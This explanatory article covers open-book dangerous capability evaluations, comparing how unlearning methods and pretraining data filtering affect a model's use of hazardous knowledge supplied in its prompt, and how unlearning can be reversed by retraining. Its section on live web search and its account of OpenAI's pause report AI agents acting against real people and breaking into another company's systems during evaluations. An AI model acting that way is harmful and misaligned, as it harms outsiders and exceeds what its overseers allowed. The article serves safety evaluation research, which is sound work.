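# Open-book dangerous capability evaluations: testing AI models with hazardous knowledge supplied in context

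## What is an open-book test of dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. In many of these tests, the model has to answer questions from what it learned in training, like a student taking an exam without notes. An open-book test gives the model relevant documents first, or lets it search for them. This is closer to ordinary use, because anyone with a chatbot can paste in a scientific paper, and many chatbots can find papers themselves.

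### What the evaluations are for

Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that a capability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An evaluation should therefore measure the added risk, meaning what a particular person or group can do with the model that they couldn't do with the tools they already have. This difference is usually called uplift. It depends heavily on the user, because even without the model, a state laboratory can do far more than an amateur. Uplift is separate from alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended, so a perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if its user intends harm.

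Developers run many of these tests in-house but increasingly bring in outside evaluators before a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. For example, the independent evaluator SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. SecureBio used sets of difficult biology questions, longer tasks for the model to carry out as an agent, tests of whether the model refuses hazardous requests, and questioning by virologists (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). On one misuse benchmark, an early version of the model with its external filters off refused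 only 2.1% of requests, while previous models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request.

Governments also test models. The UK does so through its AI Security Institute (AISI), and in August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

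Major decisions depend on the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company's systems during an evaluation. For both reasons, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its research computers, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

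In its best-known decision of this kind, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people who have basic technical training make progress towards weapons of mass destruction, as Ho and Berg (2025) recount in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to go further and pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

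The EU AI Act now requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate biological risks, but gives them wide discretion over how. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that regulators struggle to compare results across providers. Two results may not be comparable, for example, if one model had documents to read during the test and the other did not.

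### Weights and context

A language model can draw on knowledge in its weights and information in its context. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Training adjusts them, which lets the model recall some facts from the training text without having that text in front of it. The context is the text available to the model while it answers, including the prompt and any attached documents or search results. The context window is the limit on how much text fits.

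In-context learning means using information or examples in the context to do something new. The model's weights don't change, so it keeps nothing from that text once the text is gone. Retrieval means finding relevant text, by web search or in a store of documents, and adding it to the context.

A language model that has memorized few facts can still work from a passage it is given. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymized text so that they would learn as few facts as possible. Without a passage to consult, one such model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3.9% of the questions in a standard factual test correctly, compared with 34.7% for its ordinary counterpart. But when questions came with a passage, the models trained on anonymized text were better than ordinary ones at judging how likely their answers were to be right. Their calibration error, the gap between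 confidence and accuracy, was 0.091, compared with 0.128 for the ordinary models.

Safety researchers have two main ways of keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights. In data filtering, the developer removes text on a hazardous subject from the training data before training the model. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, which researchers specify with a "forget set" of texts or facts. Neither method changes the contents of a paper that a user attaches later.

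Filtering pretraining data is especially attractive for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can often remove protections added after training with little effort, but adding knowledge the model never learned takes more work. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, as AISI notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

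### Four ways to open the book

In a closed-book evaluation, the model answers from its weights alone. For example, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of how well models remember obscure facts, gives the model only the question, without sources or tools. In an open-book evaluation, the model has relevant documents in its context or can retrieve them.

An open-book score is hard to interpret without the same system's closed-book score. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two systems both score 0.60 with documents. Without documents, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the documents added 0.50 to the first system's score but only 0.10 to the second's.

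People also use "open-book", or similar terms, for at least four test conditions that make quite different demands on a model.

Worked examples in the prompt are the easiest material to mistake for an open book. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study of models trained on filtered data, used few-shot prompting, showing models 16 solved questions from outside the test before asking a new one. These examples show the model what a good answer looks like and may help it recall something it partly knows, but they don't supply the missing fact, so the test is still closed-book. If the score rises, either the model knew more than it had shown or it has become better at taking the test.

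A different kind of test supplies one passage that contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues built a 1,000-question test this way from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They had another AI model write questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then asked each question twice, with and without the abstract. The comparison is clean because only the passage changes, but answering with the abstract takes little beyond reading comprehension. *NanoKnow* (2026), a harmless study of small models on trivia, illustrates the problem. Its models did better with the passage that came with each question than with a passage from their training data that happened to contain the answer. The training passage was like a textbook, whereas the tailored passage, like an abstract that makes a question trivial, was closer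 to an answer booklet.

With a long document or a collection, the answer is in there somewhere, perhaps in pieces, and the model has to find the pieces and join them up. Xia tested five open-weight models on the same questions with no evidence, with the key passages isolated, with the full long text, and with a selection that a retrieval system had picked out. To compare the conditions Xia takes the gain from the long text and divides it by the gain from the isolated passages:

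(score with long text − score with nothing) ÷ (score with key passages − score with nothing)

A result near 1 means the long text helped the model nearly as much as the key passages alone, while a result near 0 means it barely helped. If the key passages bring no gain, the ratio isn't meaningful. In Xia's artificial tests, the models recovered less when the same evidence was inside a long input, so a good score on single abstracts doesn't guarantee a good score on whole papers.

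With live web search, the answer may not be available to the model. The model has to choose what to search for, assess the results and notice its mistakes. Of the four, this is probably the closest to what a real attacker would do, which is why AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation. It is also the hardest to control. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work.

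### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on filtering and unlearning relies on one set of questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe the steps someone would have to take to cause harm and where an AI model might help.

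The questions are a "proxy" because publishing truly dangerous questions and answers would itself be a hazard. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous information, is closely related to it or is one component of it. The team removed anything that experts thought was sensitive. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls.

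Li and colleagues tested whether surrounding knowledge is a fair proxy for hazardous knowledge. They gave a small open-weight model, Zephyr-7B, 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. It scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This result is encouraging and suggests that knowing the neighboring facts goes along with knowing the hazardous ones, but it comes from one model, and the private questions were also multiple-choice. It doesn't show whether either kind of knowledge goes along with being able to make a weapon.

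WMDP does not test that ability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it covers only factual knowledge, while real biological risk may depend on other skills, such as interpreting images or using tools over many steps. A model can also guess some of the answers from the options alone. Ho and Berg compare many of the items to science quiz questions, and they reported in mid-2025 that leading models had largely saturated the benchmark. They consider a poor score on such benchmarks good evidence that a model adds little risk, but find a high score ambiguous.

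A poor score on a closed-book test is reassuring only if the model will have to work without reference material.

WMDP remains a standard benchmark for research on removing knowledge from models. Li and colleagues published it with an unlearning method, RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random direction so that later stages of processing can't use it. RMU reduced one 34-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still used the benchmark this way, with WMDP's own collection of papers and documents as the forget set. Li and colleagues' main result was closed-book, because the model saw only the question and its four options, and the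 researchers took whichever letter it rated most likely as its answer.

### Two invented models

Suppose a developer trains two models the same way, except that it filters a hazardous subject out of one model's training data. Both models take the same multiple-choice test, with four options per question, once closed-book and once with a passage that contains the answer. The models and their scores are invented.

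| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 60% | 90% |
| Filtered model | 27% | 88% |
| Guessing at random | 25% | 25% |

Guessing earns 25%, so only points above that are informative. On the closed-book test, the unfiltered model scores 35 points above chance and the filtered model scores 2 points above, so filtering removed about 94% of the above-chance score. On the open-book test, the models score 65 and 63 points above chance, so filtering removed only about 3%.

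It may help to turn the scores into knowledge. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that simple assumption the unfiltered model knows about 47% of the answers unaided and the filtered one about 3%. With the passage they can answer about 87% and 84%. The passage was worth 30 points to the unfiltered model and 61 to the filtered one, which makes sense, because the filtered model had more to gain from it. (*NanoKnow* found a similar pattern in its trivia: a passage helped the smaller models relatively more than the larger ones.)

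Both results are correct, but they apply to different users. The closed-book score of 27% applies to a user who has only a question, while the open-book score of 88% applies to one who already has the right document and might have got part of the way just by reading it. A developer deciding whether to publish the filtered model's weights, which nobody can take back once people have downloaded them, must choose which score to base that decision on.

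## Does unlearned knowledge return when it is supplied in the prompt?

The hypothetical filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one when given the right passage. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that real models will behave the same way, however thoroughly a developer unlearns the dangerous subject. Their Google DeepMind paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. In later experiments by other researchers, many unlearned models did far worse than the argument suggests, and some couldn't use an answer given in the prompt. Whether this is good for safety depends largely on why the models failed.

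### The argument

Unlearning began as a privacy tool for companies that had to remove a person's data from a trained model on request. The forget set is a definite list of training documents, and unlearning succeeds if nobody can tell the resulting model from one trained from scratch without those documents. Exact unlearning guarantees this. Approximate unlearning only comes close, but people nearly always use it for large language models because retraining them costs too much.

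In content regulation, the developer instead wants a model that can't do a certain thing, such as help with a biological weapon, and no list of documents corresponds to that ability. The knowledge behind it may have come from anywhere in the training data, including ordinary textbooks. WMDP, for example, comes with a collection of texts for models to unlearn, and *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, checked whether those texts cover the benchmark's questions. For cybersecurity, only 46.1% of the correct answers shared even one long keyword with the collection. For biology, the share was 92.9%, but many of the matches were coincidences of wording.

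Unlearning meets its privacy goal once a person's record is gone from the weights, even if that person later pastes the record into a chat. But when a developer wants a model that can't help with weapons, unlearning has failed if the model helps once someone attaches a relevant paper.

Shumailov and colleagues use a toy world to show why removing knowledge from a model isn't enough. The world has six basic facts, or "axioms": ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A model can combine these into concepts, or "theorems". Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

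Suppose knowledge of tigers is forbidden, and the developer removes the concept from the model perfectly. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so if a user writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, it can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove "big" and "striped", but then the model would lose its knowledge of zebras, which isn't forbidden. Real sciences overlap in the same way. A model needs to know a good deal of chemistry to answer school chemistry questions, and dangerous chemistry draws on some of the same facts.

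"Ununlearning" is the paper's word for the return of missing knowledge through the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues put the claim as an informal equation:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one, and X̂ is the forbidden material. The paper also uses X̂ loosely for questions about that material. In words, the unlearned model with the right context gives about the same answers as the original model gave without it.

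The last step extends the argument to models that never saw the material. By the privacy standard, a model that never trained on anything about tigers is as good as unlearning can get. But that model can still read the sentence about a big, striped cat in its prompt. So better unlearning methods won't help, and if the argument works, it also applies to data filtering.

Most of this is hard to dispute, but it depends heavily on the premise that a model can reason from a description about as well as if it had learned the subject in training. The paper treats this ability as ubiquitous in current models, while granting that some tasks are hard to solve from a description alone. Tigers are an easy case because the missing concept fits in one sentence of familiar words. A missing scientific subject could involve thousands of connected facts and unfamiliar terms. The user also needs to have the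 description already.

The paper concludes that unlearning is an incomplete solution and that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. Filters have limits too, partly because whether a question is harmful can depend on the setting.

### A test with invented authors

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether an unlearned model can use removed knowledge when the prompt supplies it, an ability they named "contextual utility". Most of their experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of profiles of fictional authors, so the model couldn't have learned the facts elsewhere. They first fine-tuned the model on all the profiles, then made it unlearn some of them, 5% by default.

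They asked each question about a forgotten author twice, once on its own and once with the reference answer in the prompt. Supplying the answer itself makes this about as easy as an open-book test gets. Another language model marked each reply right or wrong, and agreed with a human marker on 97.5% of 120 sampled replies.

All six unlearning methods reduced contextual utility on Gemma-2B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google, by 15.5% to 100% compared with the same model before unlearning. On Alibaba's larger Qwen3-8B, five of the methods reduced it by 13.4% to 100%, while the sixth, UNDIAL, caused almost no loss.

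One question asked where Hina Ameen, an invented author, grew up, and the prompt included the answer, Karachi. Gemma answered Tokyo after unlearning with a method called NPO. After unlearning with RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, the model produced a string of repeated syllables.

Peng and colleagues then added a term to the training objective to repair the damage. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly for the three methods they studied most closely.

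| Model and method | Without the fact | With the fact | With the fact, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 19% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 39% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 14% | 84% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0% | 5% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 38% | 97% | 98% |

The methods do different kinds of damage because they suppress knowledge in different ways. NPO trains the model to give the correct answer a lower probability than the original model did, and the answer stays improbable even when it is in the prompt. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set, and the same words also trigger this scrambling when they appear in an attached document. UNDIAL trains the model towards new outputs without directly penalizing the old ones. On Qwen, it did the least harm to the model's ability to use text in the prompt,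 but it was also weak at removing the targeted knowledge (first column).

The repair works on prompts that contain both the question and the forgotten fact. On these prompts, it penalizes the new model for straying from the original one:

average over the forget set of KL( p_new(· | question, fact) ‖ p_original(· | question, fact) )

Here p is the probability a model gives each possible reply, and KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with zero meaning they match. The ordinary unlearning terms still train the model to fail when it has only the question, so the training now treats recalling a fact differently from reading it in the prompt.

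With the repair, Gemma after RMU answered 1% of the questions correctly without the fact and 99% with it. This is almost exactly the model that Shumailov and colleagues had in mind, one that has lost the knowledge but can still use it when the prompt supplies it. General ability also hardly changed, so the reading failure was a side effect that forgetting didn't require, and one extra term removed most of it.

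The 99% somewhat overstates the repair, though, because the extra training used the same forgotten facts, in the same kind of prompt, as the test. Peng and colleagues also tried harder prompts on Gemma. When they hid the fact in a longer, noisy paragraph, the repaired RMU model got 60.5% right, against 1% for the unrepaired one. The repaired model scored 54% when the prompt contained the fact plus two contradictory statements, and 34.5% with five. Some of that drop may be ordinary confusion in a very small model. The study tested models of at most 8 billion parameters and used only harmless content, so it provides little evidence of how a frontier model would handle a difficult scientific paper.

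### Five examples in the prompt

One experiment seems to contradict the ununlearning argument. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made Yi-6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn paper abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. They used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the model's errors on the material to be forgotten. Accuracy on that material fell from 78.90% to zero.

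Putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised the unlearned model's accuracy to 0.01%. A short round of further training on the forget set raised it to 78.21%, close to its level before unlearning.

The context recovered none of the unlearned knowledge, while retraining recovered nearly all of it. But the five examples were demonstrations placed before the original test inputs, which makes them closer to worked examples than to an open book. In Shumailov and colleagues' scenario, the user explains what a tiger is. Showing the model five other forbidden animals doesn't explain that, so there is no reason to expect it to work as well.

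The procedure also badly damaged the model. Xu and colleagues report results for a slightly gentler version, with a lower learning rate. Even then, accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 39.6% to zero. A model this damaged probably can't read any text, whether or not it covers the unlearned material. The experiment covered only one model and one fairly crude unlearning method, so it's weak evidence about whether a model that still works after unlearning can use a document.

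Recovery after further training is better evidence that the damage was shallow. Training on a tenth of the forget set brought accuracy back to 67.28%, and training on unrelated text, in the same amount as the full forget set, brought it to 65.66%. Part of that recovery is presumably general competence, which the model had also lost. But unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts, so what came back after that training was either general skill or knowledge that had survived in the weights while every prompt-based test gave a score near zero.

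### Ignorance and suppression

Shumailov and colleagues' argument is about ideal unlearning, which leaves a model ignorant of a subject but able to read about it. Many real methods instead train the model to fail whenever the subject comes up, even when the prompt supplies the information. A closed-book test can't distinguish this suppression from ignorance, because the model fails in both cases. When the prompt includes the missing fact, an ignorant model can answer, but a suppressed one often still can't.

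Suppression can depend on something as superficial as a single word. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model unlearn the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, then asked it which letter is the first to appear for a second time in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After unlearning with any of five existing methods, the model got it wrong or wrote gibberish, and the RMU version just repeated the word "Answer". The question has nothing to do with the disaster, but the word "Challenger" appeared in the experiment's training data only in material to forget, so the models learned to fail at the word. The model still answered correctly after unlearning with a sixth method, which Peleg and colleagues designed.

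*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Words from the forget set act as the trigger. When one appears in a harmless question, the reply may be fluent but wrong, or nonsense.

A document on the unlearned subject, pasted into the prompt, contains many such words. That would explain why Peng and colleagues' models failed at a task that required almost no reasoning.

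### Tests on hazardous-knowledge proxies

The invented authors and the space shuttle are a long way from biological weapons, but two studies from 2026 found similar behavior with WMDP.

Most unlearning benchmarks test forgotten and retained subjects separately, and *Position* (2024), a critique of these benchmarks, argued that many of them ignore how the two depend on each other. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of subject in one prompt. They placed a WMDP item before an unrelated, harmless question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and scored only the harmless answer. They tested Zephyr-7B, the small model Li and colleagues had used.

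After RMU, Zephyr scored 56.5% on ordinary MMLU questions, close to the original model's 58.1%. When a WMDP item preceded the MMLU question, the RMU model scored 29.5%, not much better than guessing, while the original scored 55.9%. When asked only what pigment makes plants green, the RMU model answered chlorophyll. When the same question followed a harmless introduction that used terms such as "biosecurity", it wrote "This is a saaaa".

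Ling and colleagues blame the random direction in which RMU pushes the model's internal activity. Their own method steers it towards the activity that the model shows on ordinary text. To check that the direction mattered, they steered one model towards that activity and another away from it. The two models had almost the same scores on WMDP biology (29.3% and 29.5%) and MMLU (56.6% and 57.1%), so a developer who looked only at these two usual scores would have thought them equally good. On harmless questions after a WMDP item, however, the first scored 43.0% and the second 24.0%.

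In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe, expert-level biology questions on topics close to the hazardous ones in WMDP. Llama-3-8B answered all of them correctly before unlearning, but only 26% after RMU and between 29% and 48% after four other unlearning methods. Zephyr fell from 98% to 47% after RMU, although its general MMLU score hardly changed. The exact figures deserve some caution because human experts didn't check the biology questions and RMU also did a lot of general damage to Llama in this study. Llama showed the same pattern on cybersecurity questions, which an expert did check, falling from 97% to 25% after RMU.

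Neither study quite repeats Peng and colleagues' experiment on a dangerous subject. Ling and colleagues never scored whether the model could use the hazardous text, only whether it could get past it. Diamant and colleagues came closer by putting various kinds of context before WMDP questions, including paragraphs from the forget set and from Wikipedia, and other questions with their answers. But a paragraph from the forget set needn't contain the answer to the question that follows it, and *SHRED*'s keyword count suggests that, at least in cybersecurity, it often won't. Diamant and colleagues also dropped one way of generating prompts because it leaked clues and partial answers. This was sensible for finding out whether the old knowledge was still in the weights, which was their purpose, but in an open-book test the prompt is supposed to contain the answer.

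The evidence that RMU stops a model from using a supplied fact comes from harmless facts, but the WMDP results are good evidence that RMU disrupts a model's behavior on prompts related to the hazardous subject. A model that can't name chlorophyll after reading the word "biosecurity" is unlikely to manage to work through a virology paper. A larger model, or one unlearned with a gentler method, might well do so.

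### Why privacy and misuse researchers want opposite scores

Peng and colleagues treat low contextual utility as a defect, and for privacy it is one. A privacy engineer wants a model that answers perfectly when given the document and can't answer without it. Suppose a customer has asked a company to remove her medical history from its model. A month later she uploads her own records and asks for a summary. The company has no reason to refuse, and a string of repeated syllables wouldn't help her. Similarly, a publisher may want a copyrighted book removed from the weights, while a reader who owns the book wants help with a chapter.

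Someone testing for misuse wants the model to fail both with and without the document in the prompt. If the document is a hazardous paper and the user means harm, a model with perfect contextual utility poses the problem that Shumailov and colleagues described. In a misuse test, the 99% score is therefore a failure, although it is a success for contextual utility.

This matters because the two fields share their methods. RMU came out of research on weapons knowledge, and Peng and colleagues repaired it for privacy. A developer who used the repaired version on a hazardous subject would get an excellent closed-book score and quite possibly a model that reads hazardous documents better than before. The usual tests would not reveal this change, so the developer would also need to run an open-book test.

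Some other privacy tools do even less against misuse. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes systems that "forget" a document by deleting it from the store they retrieve from, without changing the model. This is enough when a customer wants her records removed, but it doesn't help if a user supplies his own copy of the deleted document in the prompt.

A low open-book score, whatever its cause, offers some reassurance about misuse when a model runs only on a company's own servers, because users usually can't retrain it. But the crude barrier that unlearning creates also hinders legitimate research, since biologists who study vaccines use the same words as everyone else in the field. A low score is much less reassuring for an open-weight model, because anyone can train it further. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a short round of training undid nearly all the forgetting.

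Asking harmless questions in the same setting can help an evaluator interpret a low score. If the model fails on the hazardous document but handles a safe paper from the same field, it may lack the background to understand the hazardous one. If it also does poorly on the safe paper, or on a question about chlorophyll, suppression is the more likely cause. Ling and colleagues used the models from O'Brien and colleagues as a reference for this kind of comparison. A model trained without the hazardous text should answer harmless questions much like its unfiltered counterpart, so if an unlearned model behaves very differently from both, unlearning has probably had a side effect.

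Filtering training data doesn't by itself teach a model to answer badly when a subject comes up. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their filtered model scored low on WMDP only because it was unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. They trained it and the unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items from other sources. Both improved by only about 2 percentage points and the gap between them remained, so they attributed the low score to "genuine ignorance". If they're right, the filtered model is much closer to the one in the tiger example than most unlearned models are. Only the difficulty of the material would then keep it from using a paper supplied in the prompt.

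## Can models trained on filtered data use hazardous text they are given?

Filtered models are a fairer test of Shumailov and colleagues' argument than unlearned ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained several filtered models from scratch and asked them the same questions with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Filtering kept most of the targeted knowledge out of the weights and held up well against retraining, but it barely hindered the models when the prompt contained the answer. The team, from EleutherAI (a research group that publishes its models openly), AISI and the University of Oxford, released the study in August 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

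### The models and the filter

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from web pages. Half of the last 50 billion was more web text, and most of the rest was scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of questions with answers. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn enough about the subject for a filter to make a visible difference. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once to reach the same total. The training was otherwise identical, so any difference in the models' knowledge should come from the filter.

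The filter has two stages. The first is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model drew up from the biology papers that come with WMDP. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, and more than 90% of documents did. The second stage is a classifier, a small model that reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it covers the unwanted topic. A probability of just over 1% was enough to remove a document. The paper gives the example of advice to cover your cough, which contains a term on the list but passes the classifier.

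The "strong" filter removed every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents (about 35 million) in the main part of training and 9.36% in the final part. The "weak" filter was the same in the main part, but in the final part it used the classifier and removed 4.96%.

In a set of labeled documents, the word list flagged 98% of those on the unwanted subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even with both stages running throughout.

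### What the filtered models didn't know

The researchers used two closed-book versions of WMDP's biology questions. One was ordinary multiple choice, without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other was a "cloze" test, in which the model was never shown the four options together. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted it for the answer's length, and counted the answer with the highest result as the model's choice. Random guessing scores about 25% on either test.

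EleutherAI's download page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists scores for most of the model family. The last column averages four general tests of factual knowledge, everyday physics, reading and common sense. Circuit-breaking, in the last two rows, is a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General tests |
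|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Very light filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit-breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Strong filter, with circuit-breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 52.6% |

The strong filter lowered the model's cloze test score to chance while barely reducing its general abilities. Even the very light filter, which removed less than 1% of the documents in the main part of training, eliminated about 60% of the above-chance cloze score, so most of what the benchmark measures seems to come from a small fraction of the text.

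On the multiple-choice test, both filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing. Some of that is probably test-taking skill, since the answer options can still contain clues. But a model with vague knowledge of a subject may also do better when it can compare four answers, so it is fair to call these models "ignorant" only on the harder test.

The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge. If it guessed whenever it hadn't learned the answer, its score of 43% implies that it had learned about 24% of the answers, and its cloze score implies about 15%. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50% on the full benchmark and spent the rest of their computing budget on the filtered versions. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. A filter for a commercial model would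 have to keep out considerably more knowledge.

### Retraining on the missing subject

The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on WMDP's biology papers for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights), using about 300 million tokens of text. Earlier defenses, which developers had added after training, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

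The filtered models learned something from the papers. However, their scores stayed well below the unfiltered model's, as O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a forum post about the study. The unfiltered model with circuit-breaking returned to its original level after a small amount of the same training.

O'Brien and colleagues count a filter as resistant if the retrained model still scores below the unfiltered one, and they don't expect any filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. They concede that 10,000 training steps isn't very much, because someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get than more steps. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly hazardous collection would probably take more expertise to assemble. This obstacle matters much less to a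 user who already has the document that answers their question and can paste it in.

The researchers also retrained the models on harmless encyclopedia articles. This quickly undid circuit-breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Like the unrelated text in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the articles can't have taught a model the missing material, so the circuit-broken model must already have had the knowledge. The filtered models had no comparable knowledge to recover, and their unchanged scores after retraining are better evidence of this than any single low score.

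### The same questions with the abstract

For the 1,000-question open-book test, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP's biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts but far better with them, nearly matching the unfiltered model. The chart doesn't give exact scores, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models may perform best when they have knowledge in their weights as well as information in the context, which would give the unfiltered model a small advantage even when every model can read the answer.

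Shumailov and colleagues predicted this result for a model that never trained on the forbidden subject. It helps that the filter was fairly narrow. It removed documents about one part of biology and only slightly affected results on general tests, including school and college biology questions. In terms of the toy example, the filter removed text about tigers but left text about cats and stripes.

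Retraining a filtered model on hundreds of millions of tokens of papers on the subject didn't bring it up to the level of the unfiltered one, while giving it a single abstract very nearly did. But the two experiments test different abilities. After retraining, the model has to remember facts from thousands of papers and answer questions on any of them without a text to consult, whereas in the open-book test it needs only one fact, which is in the text it has just been given.

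The researchers compare the open-book test to perfect retrieval, where the model always gets the right document with no irrelevant or contradictory text around it. Real searches are messier, and Peng and colleagues' repaired models did much worse when the fact was in a noisy paragraph. O'Brien and colleagues also say that people who can search for a document could read it without the model. They see the result as useful for closed models, because a company could filter the training data and let only trusted users connect the model to a database on the missing subject.

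### How circuit-breaking blocks a supplied answer

Filtering changes what a model learns, while circuit-breaking changes how a trained model processes a subject. At each layer of a language model, the text produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal activity, which can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction. Circuit-breaking trains small additions to the weights, in this study at six of the model's 32 layers, with two goals. On harmless text, the activity should stay as it was. On the forget set, the new arrow should be at right angles to the old one:

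cos(angle between the new and the original activity) ≈ 0

Circuit-breaking pushes the model's activity away from its direction in the original model, whereas RMU uses a random direction. A cosine of 1 between the new and original activity would mean that the direction hadn't changed. At 0, the new activity has no component in the original direction, and the later layers should be able to use little of it.

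O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version with "latent adversarial training". This method repeatedly alters the model's internal activity to make an unwanted answer more likely, and the model learns to avoid the answer anyway.

When the researchers added either version of circuit-breaking to the filtered models, the models did badly on the open-book test even though the text contained the answer. This is probably because circuit-breaking responds to the subject wherever the words come from, as RMU did in Peng and colleagues' experiments, but here the researchers wanted the model to fail.

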